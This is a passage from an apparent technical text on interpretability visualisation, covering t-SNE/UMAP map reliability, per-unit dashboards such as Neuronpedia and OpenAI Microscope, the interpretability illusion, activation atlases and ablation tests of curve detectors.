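If an expected group is missing from a map, the neighbour probabilities may not contain it, or the program may have lost it while placing the points. A 2025 method by van der Hoorn and colleagues distinguishes these cases by checking the weighted links between inputs that the relationship phase produces. A point's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label. If its links have weights of 0.6 and 0.3 to its own class and 0.1 to another, its precision is 0.9. Its recall, which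 differs from the neighbour recall above, is the fraction of its class that it has links to.

If precision is low, the drawing stage is unlikely to produce the expected clusters, and the researcher should change the perplexity or doubt the grouping. If the links match the labels well but the map still shows no clusters, the problem is in the drawing stage. Precision alone favours very small neighbourhoods, which can produce false clumps, so the researcher needs to measure recall too. Both measures depend on labels. For the SVHN digits, precision could be high but recall low, because dark eights would have few links to light ones.

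Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, need no labels. They freeze a finished map, add one new input x and find the position y where it fits best:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_y L(y; x)$$

L contains only the parts of the cost that involve the new point. This "leave-one-out map" shows where any input would land, including inputs nobody has collected. If an input moves gradually from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another but its position on the map jumps across the gap, inputs that mix the two clusters will look like clear members of one.

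The perturbation score measures how far a point moves when its input changes moderately. A high score means the map may overstate how clearly the point belongs to its cluster. In a t-SNE map of CIFAR-10 features from ResNet-18, an image classifier, images with ambiguous predictions still landed in well-separated clusters, and many of them had high perturbation scores. The singularity score measures how sensitive a point's position is to extremely small changes in its input, and a high score means the map may have split into false fragments. More points have high singularity scores at low perplexities, so Liu and colleagues plot the scores against perplexity and advise choosing a value at or above the bend where the curve levels off.

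The method assumes that adding one point hardly moves the others. On four data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, removing a point changed the map by only 3 to 7 percent. Bergam and colleagues' single central point violates this assumption, so the scores may be misleading when the data contain a similar point.

Other tools deal with points that have no single right position. GhostUMAP2 gives points several positions within one UMAP map, to show how much their placement depends on the randomness in UMAP's procedure. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) addresses a different cause, that an input may belong to two dissimilar neighbourhoods. Its example is the word "jaguar", which is close to both big cats and car makers, so an ordinary map has to place it near one group or near neither. Trustworthiness and continuity may reveal that the point has lost neighbours,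 but they can't show whether the map was poorly drawn or no single position could have kept them all.

Their method starts from UMAP's links and removes the redundant ones. It then looks for points without which the nearby points would fall into separate groups. Each of these points gets one copy per group, and UMAP draws the map with the copies included.

They tried this on the hidden activations of a convolutional network trained on SVHN. On the ordinary map, an image of a 1 that the network had misread as a 7 appeared only among the sevens. After splitting, a second copy appeared among the ones, so the layer had also represented the image's similarity to the correct class. Rauber and colleagues had seen a related case, in which the map placed two training images of a 7 near the ones although the network classified them correctly. They suggested that the last layer might have overfitted.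 The two images may also have had neighbours in both groups, with the map able to show only one set. Listing each image's nearest neighbours in the layer would show whether this was so.

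## Dashboards that show one unit at a time

A map shows a whole layer in one picture, so finding out what a single unit responds to requires a different tool. Since 2015, researchers have built programs and websites that give each unit its own page. These dashboards show several kinds of evidence about the unit side by side, so readers can check a guess based on one kind against the others.

| Part of the page | Question it answers | What it can miss |
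|---|---|---|
| Optimised picture | What activates the unit most, natural or not? | everything short of the maximum |
| Top dataset examples | Which real inputs activate it most? | anything the collection lacks |
| Histogram of activations | How often is the unit active, and how strongly? | what those inputs have in common |
| Examples from lower levels | Does the pattern hold when the unit is only weakly active? | rare kinds of input |
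| Effect on the output | Which answers does the unit make more or less likely? | effects that pass through later layers |
| Automatic label | How would a language model describe the unit? | evidence the labelling model never saw |

Dashboards for image networks rely mainly on the first two parts. Those for language models usually drop the first and keep the others.

### Pages for image networks

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Deep Visualization Toolbox. The user holds an object up to a webcam or loads a photograph, and sees how every channel of a chosen layer responds. In the paper's network, a close copy of AlexNet, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each shown as a small grey image of 13 by 13 positions. Selecting a channel enlarges its image and brings up nine images optimised to activate it,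 the nine training patches that activate it most, and a picture of which parts of those patches contributed to the activation.

Live input can overturn an interpretation of a channel within seconds. The top nine patches for channel 151 were all human faces, but the channel also responded to a cat's face and to lions. Channel 2 responded most strongly to dog faces, and none of its top nine images contains a flower, yet it was also active on the flowers of a blanket. The optimised images did contain hints of flowers.

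The toolbox identified channels by number. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the numbers with optimised pictures. For each position in a photograph, its interface for GoogLeNet lists the channels in order of activation and shows each as a picture, such as a floppy ear or a dog's snout. Hovering over a channel shows where in the photograph it is active and which classes it supports. Clicking on it leads to the channels in earlier layers that feed it and those in later layers that it feeds.

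The team estimated a channel's support for a class by multiplying its activation by the rate at which raising that activation would raise the class's score. If the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 and the Labrador score rises by 0.5 per unit, the channel's estimated support is 2 points. This assumes that the rate stays the same as the activation falls to 0, and the same assumption failed for token swaps in language models. The team trusted the estimate between neighbouring layers, where the relation is almost linear, but acknowledged that recent work had found many such methods unreliable.

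They also preferred pictures to words because a single label would hide the differences between similar channels. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear channels, which differ in how far the ears droop and in what surrounds them.

OpenAI Microscope (2020) is a reference collection of pictures like these. OpenAI computed them in advance for every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine well-known networks (its announcement gives both numbers), since doing this systematically can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*, the collection contains millions of images. InfoQ (2020) reports that each unit's page shows optimised images, dataset images that strongly activate the unit, and plots of its responses to families of synthetic images.

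Microscope gives every neuron its own link, which makes claims about neurons easy to dispute. OpenAI's example is the claim that unit 447 in layer 4c of GoogLeNet detects cars by combining a wheel detector (unit 373) and a window detector (unit 237) from layer 4b. Anyone who doubts it can look at all three units in seconds. But Microscope's images are ready-made, so users can't try out a new input as they can with the toolbox's webcam.

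### Pages for language models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published a page for every latent in their SAEs of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They studied one SAE with 4,096 latents most closely, and its latent 3450 is a good example of what the histogram adds.

The latent activates on Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens are in that script, but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the latent are. That share rises from 25 percent where the latent is barely active to 98 percent above an activation of 5. A reader who looked at just the top examples would conclude that the latent responds only to Arabic script, even though most of its weakest activations are on other text.

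Bricken and colleagues deal with this by weighting each token by its activation. For example, half of a latent's active tokens might have an activation of 1, with a quarter of them in Arabic, and the other half an activation of 8, with 98 percent in Arabic. Arabic would then account for about 62 percent of the active tokens but 90 percent of the total activation. The weighting makes sense if stronger activations have more influence on the output. In a one-layer model, a token's influence is almost proportional to its activation. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive argument.

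The dashboard also shows how the latent affects the output. Multiplying the latent's direction by the weights that lead from the layer to the output gives each token in the vocabulary a logit weight, the amount that one unit of activation adds to that token's score. At one unit of activation, a logit weight of 2 multiplies the token's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 7.4. For latent 3450, the tokens with the highest weights were mostly Arabic characters and pieces of them.

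A dashboard of neurons would not have led anyone to this latent. Bricken and colleagues searched the neurons' top 20 examples for Arabic script and found only one neuron with any. It had one Arabic example, and 18 of the others were in English. A page for a single latent also omits the activity of other latents. Latent 3450 does not activate on the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent is active, so the researchers added a second view that shows every latent active on a given text.

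Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin created in 2023, hosts pages of this kind for SAEs from many research groups. Users can search the labels by meaning, run a text through a model to see which latents it activates most, or type a sentence into a latent's page to see how strongly it activates that latent. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, they can vote on labels and write their own. Users can also intervene on a model by changing its activations.

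| System | Networks covered | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Visualization Toolbox | a close copy of AlexNet, or the user's own network | needs Caffe, a framework most researchers have abandoned |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | GoogLeNet | article online; the code relies on Lucid, whose owners have archived it |
| OpenAI Microscope | image classifiers including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet v2 | announcement online; old links to neurons need checking |
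| *Towards Monosemanticity* | two language models with one layer each | online as a fixed record |
| Neuronpedia | 40 open models, among them versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama, OLMo and GPT-2 | online and maintained, with a new release in August 2026 |

Volunteers have filled some of the gap for image networks. Youngjin Shin's playground, also called *Feature Visualization*, covers more than 1,500 units of GoogLeNet. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has top images and Lucid pictures for the neurons of one version of CLIP.

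### Why the examples are real text

The pages for language models have no equivalent of the optimised picture, partly because a separate search for each of the 50 million latents and other vectors on Neuronpedia would take far too long. Scanning a corpus also provides the histogram and the weakly activating examples, which a search for the maximum can't provide.

Real text also suits automatic labelling. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 to analyse individual neurons of the much older GPT-2. Neuronpedia adapted the method. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most, with the activation of each token, and writes a short description. In one variant, Neuronpedia shows the labelling model only the 24 tokens around each maximum activation and the ten tokens that the latent makes most likely.

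Like a photograph of a bird on a branch, a real passage can contain several things that occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one the unit responds to. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had used optimised images to avoid this problem.

### Reading one page

One latent on Neuronpedia has the automatic label "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". The page uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, and the latent is active on 0.041 percent of these roughly 3.1 million tokens, or about 1,300. A reasonable first guess is that this rare latent responds to software manuals, and we would then expect it to make words such as "click" and "menu" more likely.

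Nine of the ten tokens the unit raises most relate to the idea of an example, and none relate to interfaces. Three are forms of "example", two are forms of "typical", one is "sample" and one is "örnek", Turkish for "example". Another, "ä¾ĭ", looks like an error but is how the page prints the raw bytes of 例, a Chinese character with the same meaning. The ninth, 示, is the first half of a Chinese word for "example". Only the tenth, the Korean word for "appearance", seems out of place.

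The logit weights run only from 0.10 down to 0.07, and those of the tokens that the latent makes less likely reach −0.07, so by size alone the list could be noise. The tokens' shared meaning makes the list convincing, because ten tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary would almost never have this much in common.

A better label might be "about to give an example". The original label could still be partly right, since manuals are full of examples and the latent may be active mostly there. To decide between the two, a reader can check whether the strongest activations tend to be followed by words like "example" or "typical", and then try new sentences, such as a description of a menu with no example coming and a line from a cookery book that breaks off where an example would start. If the latent is active only on the second, the new label is better.

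The old label probably went wrong because of the information the labelling model was given. The page credits the label to GPT-4o mini and to a method whose name mentions only tokens and activations. In May 2025, Neuronpedia changed a variant of this method so that the labelling model also receives the tokens with the highest logit weights.

Some pages are easier to interpret. For a latent about dashboards, Neuronpedia lists ten raised tokens, all forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with weights from 1.12 to 2.17, and no lowered token has a weight below −0.36. On other pages, the input and output differ for a good reason. According to its Neuronpedia page, a latent labelled "documentation links and related topics" raises "Introduction" and "Installation" and lowers "documentation" itself. After a link to some documentation, a section title is more likely than another "documentation". The label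 for such a latent needs to cover both what activates it and what it predicts.

A dashboard can also show a label with almost nothing to support it. Neuronpedia shows the label "managed dashboard projects" for a latent of Gemma 3 27B, but gives a density of 0.000 percent and no activating text. The tokens the latent promotes, including "Resolved", "tidy" and the German "ihren", have no obvious connection with dashboards or with one another.

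### The interpretability illusion

The main hazard is that a unit's top examples can agree with one another and still mislead, which is harder to spot than a bad label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. They ran several collections of sentences through the same unaltered network and read the sentences that activated the neuron most.

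| Collection | Sentences | What the top examples share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | they ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | they begin with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | someone takes out an object |

Any one of these lists would have led to a confident label on a dashboard. To see how common this is, annotators read sets of ten sentences from four collections. Each set contained the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or random sentences, and the annotators did not know whether a set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 sets for random directions and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections, whereas a neuron with one clear meaning would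 have about one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. In a layer with two units, for example, questions about songs might lie near (3, 0), sentences with dates near (3, 9), and all other sentences at a first coordinate close to 1. In a collection of questions, the first unit's top examples would be about songs, and in an encyclopedia they would contain dates. Each reading describes a cluster of similar sentences that happens to lie far out in the unit's direction, rather than the unit itself, which has a value of about 3 for both.

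Two of their measurements support this explanation to different degrees. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, so the collections occupy different regions of the activation space. They also scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the distances among top examples matched the distances between near neighbours. Neurons with a visible pattern scored 0.026 and the rest 0.010. The difference is statistically clear, but with both scores so low, it only weakly supports their conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local clusters.

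Unusual inputs make the problem worse, because the same few appear on many pages. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten Quora examples for 56 neurons, and the most remote 1 percent of questions filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. Leaving out the most remote 1 percent, or even 10 percent, did not remove the illusion.

Examples with weaker activations help here. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into fifths by activation and looked for tokens that became steadily more or less common from the weakest fifth to the strongest. In any single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed it in all four collections, but chance would give almost none. So some directions have a stable meaning, although the tokens were often very common ones such as "can" and "is".

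These figures should not be applied to SAE latents. The study used single coordinates of the vector that BERT computes for a special token at the start of each sentence. There is little reason to expect those coordinates to mean anything individually, and random directions did look just as meaningful. An SAE searches for better directions, but its dashboard still ranks examples from one corpus, and the corpora on Neuronpedia differ. The pages above use a large web collection, a version of the Pile without copyrighted text, and conversations with chatbots. A latent that looks specific to polite requests in the chatbot conversations might look quite different in the web collection.

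### Testing a label on other text

A mixed corpus is the easiest protection against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, using the Pile, which combines many smaller collections. The top prompts for each neuron came from at least two of these collections, but this is a low bar, since nineteen prompts from one and one from another would pass. The paper acknowledges that a neuron whose strongest activations occur only in one kind of text could still produce the illusion. Listing the top examples separately for each collection would reveal the problem with almost no extra work.

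Researchers can also test a label against a rule that doesn't depend on the network. Arabic characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard, so Bricken and colleagues could compute how Arabic each token was and compare this with the activation of latent 3450. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation was 0.74. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, a similar rule gave a correlation of 0.8. These correlations are strong, but Bricken and colleagues chose latents for which such a rule is easy to write, and note that one would be hard to write for text about fantasy games.

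For everything else, the usual method is to give the label to a language model, have it guess the activation of each token in some text, and compare the guesses with the real activations. Most of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons did badly on a test of this kind. Such a test can also reward labels that are too broad. For example, a latent might be active on "river" only in sentences about floods. If the test passages are all top examples for that latent, "river" will appear in them only in sentences about floods, and the label "the word river" will score as well as the correct one. The test also needs passages that mention rivers without floods, which a list of top examples won't contain.

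## Interactive maps and activation atlases

Checking a map requires the original activations, which someone looking at a picture in a paper doesn't have, but an interactive map can provide them. On the small map, for example, the cat in better light landed beside the teapot. If a tool listed neighbours by their distance in the layer itself, clicking on that cat would show the original cat at a distance of 4, the fox at 5.4, the car at 5.8 and the teapot last, at 8.8. The user would see that the cat and the teapot are not close in the layer, but only if they thought to click on the cat.

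### The Embedding Projector and Embedding Atlas

Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Projector*, began by asking engineers and researchers at Google how they worked with embeddings, the usual name for vectors that represent inputs. People wanted to look up a point's neighbours, see the overall layout and find directions with a meaning. The resulting web page, which is also part of TensorFlow, accepts any table of vectors, including a layer's activations. The user can:

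- click on a point to highlight its nearest neighbours and list them with their distances
- switch between t-SNE and PCA, with any two or three of the first ten components as axes
- watch t-SNE move the points, since the layout runs in the browser
- recolour the points by any column of labels
- select some points and run t-SNE or PCA on those alone
- define an axis with two text searches.

The paper doesn't state whether the listed distances were computed from the original vectors. If they weren't, the list would only repeat the map's errors.

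The custom axis runs from the average of the points that match one search to the average of those that match the other. In the table of four photographs, the average of the cat and the fox is (3.5, 1, 0) and the average of the car and the teapot is (1.5, 1, 3), so the axis is (2, 0, −3). The cat scores 8 on it, the fox 6, the car −3 and the teapot −9. Like a principal component, this axis is a direction in the layer, so activation maximisation can produce an image of it. As with a linear classifier, separating the two groups is weak evidence unless the axis also separates points that were not used to define it.

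The largest example in the paper is a PCA view of 35,000 email phrases. Smilkov and colleagues state no upper limit on the number of points, but t-SNE has to run on the user's own computer.

Apple's Embedding Atlas handles far more points. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a laptop the tool draws up to 4 million points at 60 frames per second and more than 10 million at 25. These speeds don't include computing the points' positions. The tool can compute them with UMAP, or the user can supply them, which is simplest for a hidden layer. It handles small collections entirely in the browser and uses a database on a server for larger ones.

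Linked charts are its main addition. In one example, the map shows 196,630 wine reviews, and selecting a price range in a chart filters the map. A hypothetical analyst colours the points by country, sees clusters by region and guesses that wines from the same region taste alike. But the vectors come from the text of the reviews, so the clusters might reflect only which grapes and places the reviewers mention.

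Embedding Atlas's automatic labels need more caution, because naming a false island can make it look more convincing. The tool finds clusters from the density of points on the flat map and then names them, so the clusters match the islands whether or not they reflect groups in the original data.

### How to build an activation atlas

On both of these maps, each point is a dot or the input itself, and the user has to work out what neighbouring inputs have in common. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaced the dots with optimised pictures. Their method for a layer of GoogLeNet has five steps:

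1. Run a million random ImageNet training photographs through the network. For each, record the layer's activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges.
2. Place the million vectors on a two-dimensional map with UMAP.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Make an image for each average with activation maximisation.
5. Estimate which class each cell supports most and print it as a label. Cells that contain more vectors can be drawn larger.

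Step 4 uses an unusual target. To picture a direction v, a program normally maximises the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector at one position of the image. Carter and colleagues also multiply by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\| \, \|v\|)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\cos^n(h, v)$$

If v is (1, 0), an image with activations (4, 4) has a dot product of 4 with v and scores higher than an image with activations (3, 0), even though half of its activation is unrelated to v. Multiplying the dot product by the squared cosine similarity (n = 2) lowers the first score to 4 × 0.5 = 2 and leaves the second at 3, so the search selects the image whose activations point in the same direction as v.

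In the atlas of the layer mixed4c, one region contains animal heads, followed by fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water. Other regions contain text, people and fruit. The cells showing water support "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore", so the network seems to use the setting as evidence for the animal. A gallery of single units would not easily reveal this, because it does not show which units are usually active together.

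### The baseball and the whale

Carter and colleagues also used atlases to study how the network tells similar classes apart. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", they positioned each picture horizontally by which class it supported more, and used t-SNE only for the vertical position. This makes the comparison more reliable than one on an ordinary map, because the horizontal axis doesn't depend on t-SNE.

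One picture on the shark side resembled both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In the atlas of a late layer, a similar picture supported "baseball" more than any other class. Carter and colleagues suspected that the network was using one detector for both, so they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top answer became "great white shark", then changed to "baseball" when they used a larger ball. Similarly, a picture that supported "steam locomotive" appeared to help the network recognise a scuba diver's air tank.

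They then tried ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training photographs. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 40% of the photographs. Choosing the best corner and size for each photograph raised this to about half. They also tested patches of random noise as a control, to check that the effect wasn't just due to covering up the whale.

Noise doesn't control for the presence of a second object, but an arbitrary object would rarely push a thousand-class network towards sharks. The result is therefore good evidence that a baseball makes this network more likely to predict a shark. It is weaker evidence that a single detector responds to both baseballs and sharks, since a baseball activates many units. Carter and colleagues add that they tested only one network, that some pairs of classes gave no such patches, and that patches optimised by computer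 work much more reliably. A patch of noodles, meant to turn a frying pan into a wok, was less effective. Still, the atlas suggested a surprising hypothesis that a separate experiment could test.

### Distortions in an atlas

An atlas inherits faults from both of its parents, and the averaging adds its own.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Choosing photographs | the atlas leaves out anything the sample doesn't activate |
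| UMAP or t-SNE | true neighbours land far apart, and gaps and sizes mean little |
| Averaging in cells | unlike activations blend, and rare ones disappear |
| Activation maximisation | the picture exaggerates the average and depends on the regularisers |

Suppose one cell contains the vectors for the cat, (4, 0, 0), and the teapot, (0, 2, 3). Their average is (2, 1, 1.5), so the picture would combine the patterns of all three units, although neither photograph activated all three. Averaging could also explain a finding by Carter and colleagues, who saw sand and water in separate cells in mixed4c but together in a later layer, mixed5b, and concluded that the network had fused them. A cell that averaged separate sand and water activations would look the same. Checking whether individual vectors in the cell contain both would settle the question.

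Grid size matters much as bar width does in a histogram. Large cells hide detail, and small ones contain too few vectors to give a stable average. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and other clustering algorithms in place of the grid, but judged the resulting pictures worse by eye. Judging by eye is a reasonable way to choose an attractive display, but it is weak evidence of which one describes the layer better.

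Each atlas has its own layout, so similar features can appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers. Carter and colleagues describe a vague area of mammals in mixed4a that becomes separate "peninsulas" by mixed4e. The growing variety of the pictures supports this, but the shapes of these regions are weak evidence because UMAP determines much of the white space. They also warn that they traced paths, such as one from a single fruit to many, on the finished map and don't know how those paths behave in the full activation space.

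### Maps of SAE latents

A map can also show the latents of a sparse autoencoder, with one point for each latent's direction instead of one for each input. Two latents are neighbours if they add similar vectors to the layer, even if they are active on different inputs. A latent that is never active looks the same as one that is always active, unless the map colours the points by how often each latent is active.

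People have mostly treated neighbourhoods on these maps as evidence that a network arranges concepts by meaning. According to the LessWrong post *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Anthropic's researchers defined a distance between latents in Claude Sonnet and found that the Golden Gate Bridge latent was close to those for San Francisco and California. Anyone with the latents' directions can support such a claim without a map by listing the nearest ones.

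The large-scale layout of a map is harder to interpret than its local structure. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) maps the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on GoogLeNet's layer mixed3b. The map showed structure within families of latents, such as the curve detectors, but the borders between families were blurred. Group crosscoders, a variant of SAEs designed to handle symmetries such as rotation, gave clusters that largely matched the known families. But the two maps also used different measures of distance, so the crosscoder may not account for all of the improvement.

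*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu et al., 2025) argues against mapping every latent at once, because there are too many and some are of poor quality. Its tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories. It finds the latents of Gemma 2 2B whose Neuronpedia labels are close in meaning to those concepts, then shows them on a UMAP map beside a ball mapper graph.

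A ball mapper graph represents the points without projecting them onto a plane. The program picks a radius and chooses enough points as centres for the balls to cover all the data. Each ball becomes a node, and the program links two nodes if their balls share a point. Suppose five latents lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the radius is 1.5. The ball around 0 contains the latents at 0 and 1, the ball around 2 contains those at 1, 2 and 3, and the ball around 10 contains only the latent at 10. The first two balls share the latent at 1, so the graph has one linked pair and one separate node. A link therefore always reflects closeness in the original space, but a node's position on the screen may not.

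The graph exposed errors in the UMAP map. Two latents about music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted the distance between them. One node contained latents for sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals. The graph can't fix a weakness in the tool's search, which compares the text of labels. Searching for "fox" returned latents about Fox News in layer after layer. Yan and colleagues count this among the semantic relationships that persist, but the word "fox" may explain it on its own. The finding that a wolf latent was the nearest neighbour is more informative, because it depends on the latents' directions.

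*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, uses UMAP to map sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions and compare models trained on different data. It describes the maps as mainly exploratory and qualitative.

### Does interaction prevent misreading?

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) surveys tools that use visualisation to support machine learning. Of the papers it covers, sixteen (30.8 percent) used t-SNE or a similar method. Only two seemed to acknowledge that such maps can mislead, and both had deliberately avoided them. *Embedding Comparator* (2019) similarly reduces the problem by using PCA as its default, because PCA gives the same result every time and doesn't distort the overall layout.

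A few interactive tools reveal or correct distortions in the map. *DimBridge* (2024) describes distortion-aware brushing, in which selecting an area of the map corrects the positions of the points around it. ProxiViz recolours the map as the pointer moves, shading each point from white to black according to its distance in the original data from the point nearest the pointer. If a dark point sits beside a white one, the two are not close together in the original data.

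| Tool | What it shows about the map's errors | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation atlas | nothing | – |
| Embedding Atlas | similar items, with no marking of distortion | search from a point |
| Embedding Projector | neighbours and their distances | click on a point |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | the three nearest latents, and a graph of true neighbourhoods | click, or compare two views |
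| ProxiViz | distances from one point to all others | move the pointer |

According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of the field, user studies of such maps are relatively rare. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit, 2017) is the most direct test of whether interaction helps. In it, 24 data analysts viewed eight small data sets, first as plain maps and then with the interactive tool ProxiViz. They judged whether a highlighted point was an outlier or mislabelled and whether two groups of points belonged to one cluster, and they counted clusters. Half the questions were difficult, mostly because the map was misleading.

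| Task | ProxiViz's lead in accuracy, all questions | Lead on difficult questions | Time compared with the plain map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging outliers and wrong labels | 16 points | 30 to 38 points | about 2 times |
| Judging whether two groups are one cluster | 35 points | 74 points | about 2 times |
| Counting clusters | no significant difference | no significant difference | about 3 times |

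A lead of 74 points means that analysts with the plain map were right at most 26 percent of the time on those questions, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The map misled them even though they had just been reminded that such maps contain errors. Colouring by true distance corrected this, but it didn't help analysts count clusters. They had to remember one colouring while looking at the next, and some said they felt lost. On easy counting questions, analysts scored 6 points higher with the plain map.

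The analysts were no more confident with ProxiViz than without it, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. A user who misreads a map may therefore see no need to check it, which is a problem for every tool that relies on the user to click.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Heulot and colleagues always showed the plain map first, so practice may have improved the results with ProxiViz, and they picked the difficult questions by hand. Three of the maps used classical MDS and five used NeRV, a relative of t-SNE's predecessor SNE, so the study did not test t-SNE or UMAP. The maps had at most 365 points, so an analyst could explore most of one in under a minute, which nobody could do with a million points.

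A newer study is sometimes closer to how people use these tools, but it provides less evidence about misreading. *InfoCIR* (Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for searching images with a photograph and a written change to it, such as "in autumn colors". Eight students found the target in 87.5 percent of searches with the full interface and 37.5 percent with a basic one. The interface included a UMAP map, but most of the students found the panel that suggests new search terms more useful. One said the map "explains the structure, but I cannot use it quickly".

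That map also contains a deliberate distortion. The image vectors tend to group by artistic style, so Dravilas and colleagues process them to bring out the classes before running UMAP. The search still uses the unprocessed vectors, so a user trying to find out why it returned the wrong images would not see the likely cause, the grouping by style, on the map. Dravilas and colleagues warn users not to read distances on the map literally, but this warning doesn't let users see the grouping that the processing has hidden.

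## Testing a reading by changing the network

The baseball test changed a photograph but not the network, so it couldn't show which units changed the answer from whale to shark. To find that out, a researcher has to change the units.

Feature visualisation and t-SNE can't show whether later layers use what a layer contains, because neither method depends on the weights leading out of the layer. Setting all those weights to zero would stop the layer from affecting the network's answer, but its optimised images and its map would stay the same. Suppose the network with units A, B and C computes its "car" score as A + 2C. The car photograph scores 3 + 6 = 9. Setting A to zero lowers the score to 6, and setting C to zero lowers it to 3. Setting B to zero never changes the score, although activation maximisation would produce as vivid a picture for B as for the others. A linear classifier trained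 on the activations has the same limit, since it can show that the layer contains some information but not that later layers use it.

A reading such as "this unit detects wheels, and the network uses it to recognise cars" therefore needs two kinds of test. New inputs can test the part about wheels, if the researcher predicts their activations in advance. The part about cars needs an intervention:

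1. State which output should change, and in which direction.
2. Remove the unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average (ablation), or amplify it by adding a multiple of its direction to the layer (steering).
3. Measure the change in the output.
4. Make a change of the same size to a random unit or direction, and compare.

Controls are needed because almost any large change will damage a network's answers. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) used several controls on a classifier of 70 aircraft families. For eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with recognisable meanings, such as landing gear or cockpits, he compared blurring the image patch that activated the latent with blurring a random patch. He also compared setting the latent to zero with setting a random latent to zero. As a further baseline, he passed the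 activations through the SAE without removing anything, because an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly and the error alone can change the answer. Setting a random latent to zero does nothing if it was already inactive on that image, so a latent active at a similar strength would be a fairer control.

### The curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten units in GoogLeNet's layer mixed3b, each of which seems to detect curves at a different angle. The most laborious tests were on unit 379. The paper separates four claims: that curves themselves activate the units, that many kinds of curve do so, that the units have no other important function, and that together they cover every angle. Olah and colleagues list seven lines of evidence for curve detectors.

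| Evidence | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | optimised images show curves, even with a diversity term | responses below the maximum |
| Dataset examples | strong activations come with good curves, moderate ones with flawed curves | which part of the photograph matters |
| Synthetic images | drawn curves activate the units near the expected angle | behaviour in cluttered photographs |
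| Rotated photographs | as one unit's activation falls, its neighbour's rises | angles between the units |
| Incoming weights | earlier curve and line detectors feed each unit along an arc | many small weights that nobody has explained |
| Outgoing weights | detectors for circles and spirals use the units | how much the final answer depends on them |
| Hand-built copy | weights set by hand approximate the original units | whether the copy also works on photographs |

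Feature visualisation provided a clear hypothesis and some causal evidence for it, because the search adds patterns to the image on the basis that they raise the activation. The method also revealed a weak preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve, which researchers would probably not have thought to test for. Cammarata and colleagues call this combing and list several possible explanations, including the spokes of wheels and a side effect of how the network builds its detectors.

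To test the rest of unit 379's range, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The unit is active in only 11 percent of cases, and usually weakly. The labels matched strong activations well but weak ones poorly. When images are weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 percent of the total.

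Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They support this with pictures of the previous layer's contributions to the unit, which showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. These pictures are weaker evidence than they look, because they show each earlier unit's activation multiplied by its weight into unit 379. The largest weights lie along an arc, so fragments of an arc might appear for almost any image.

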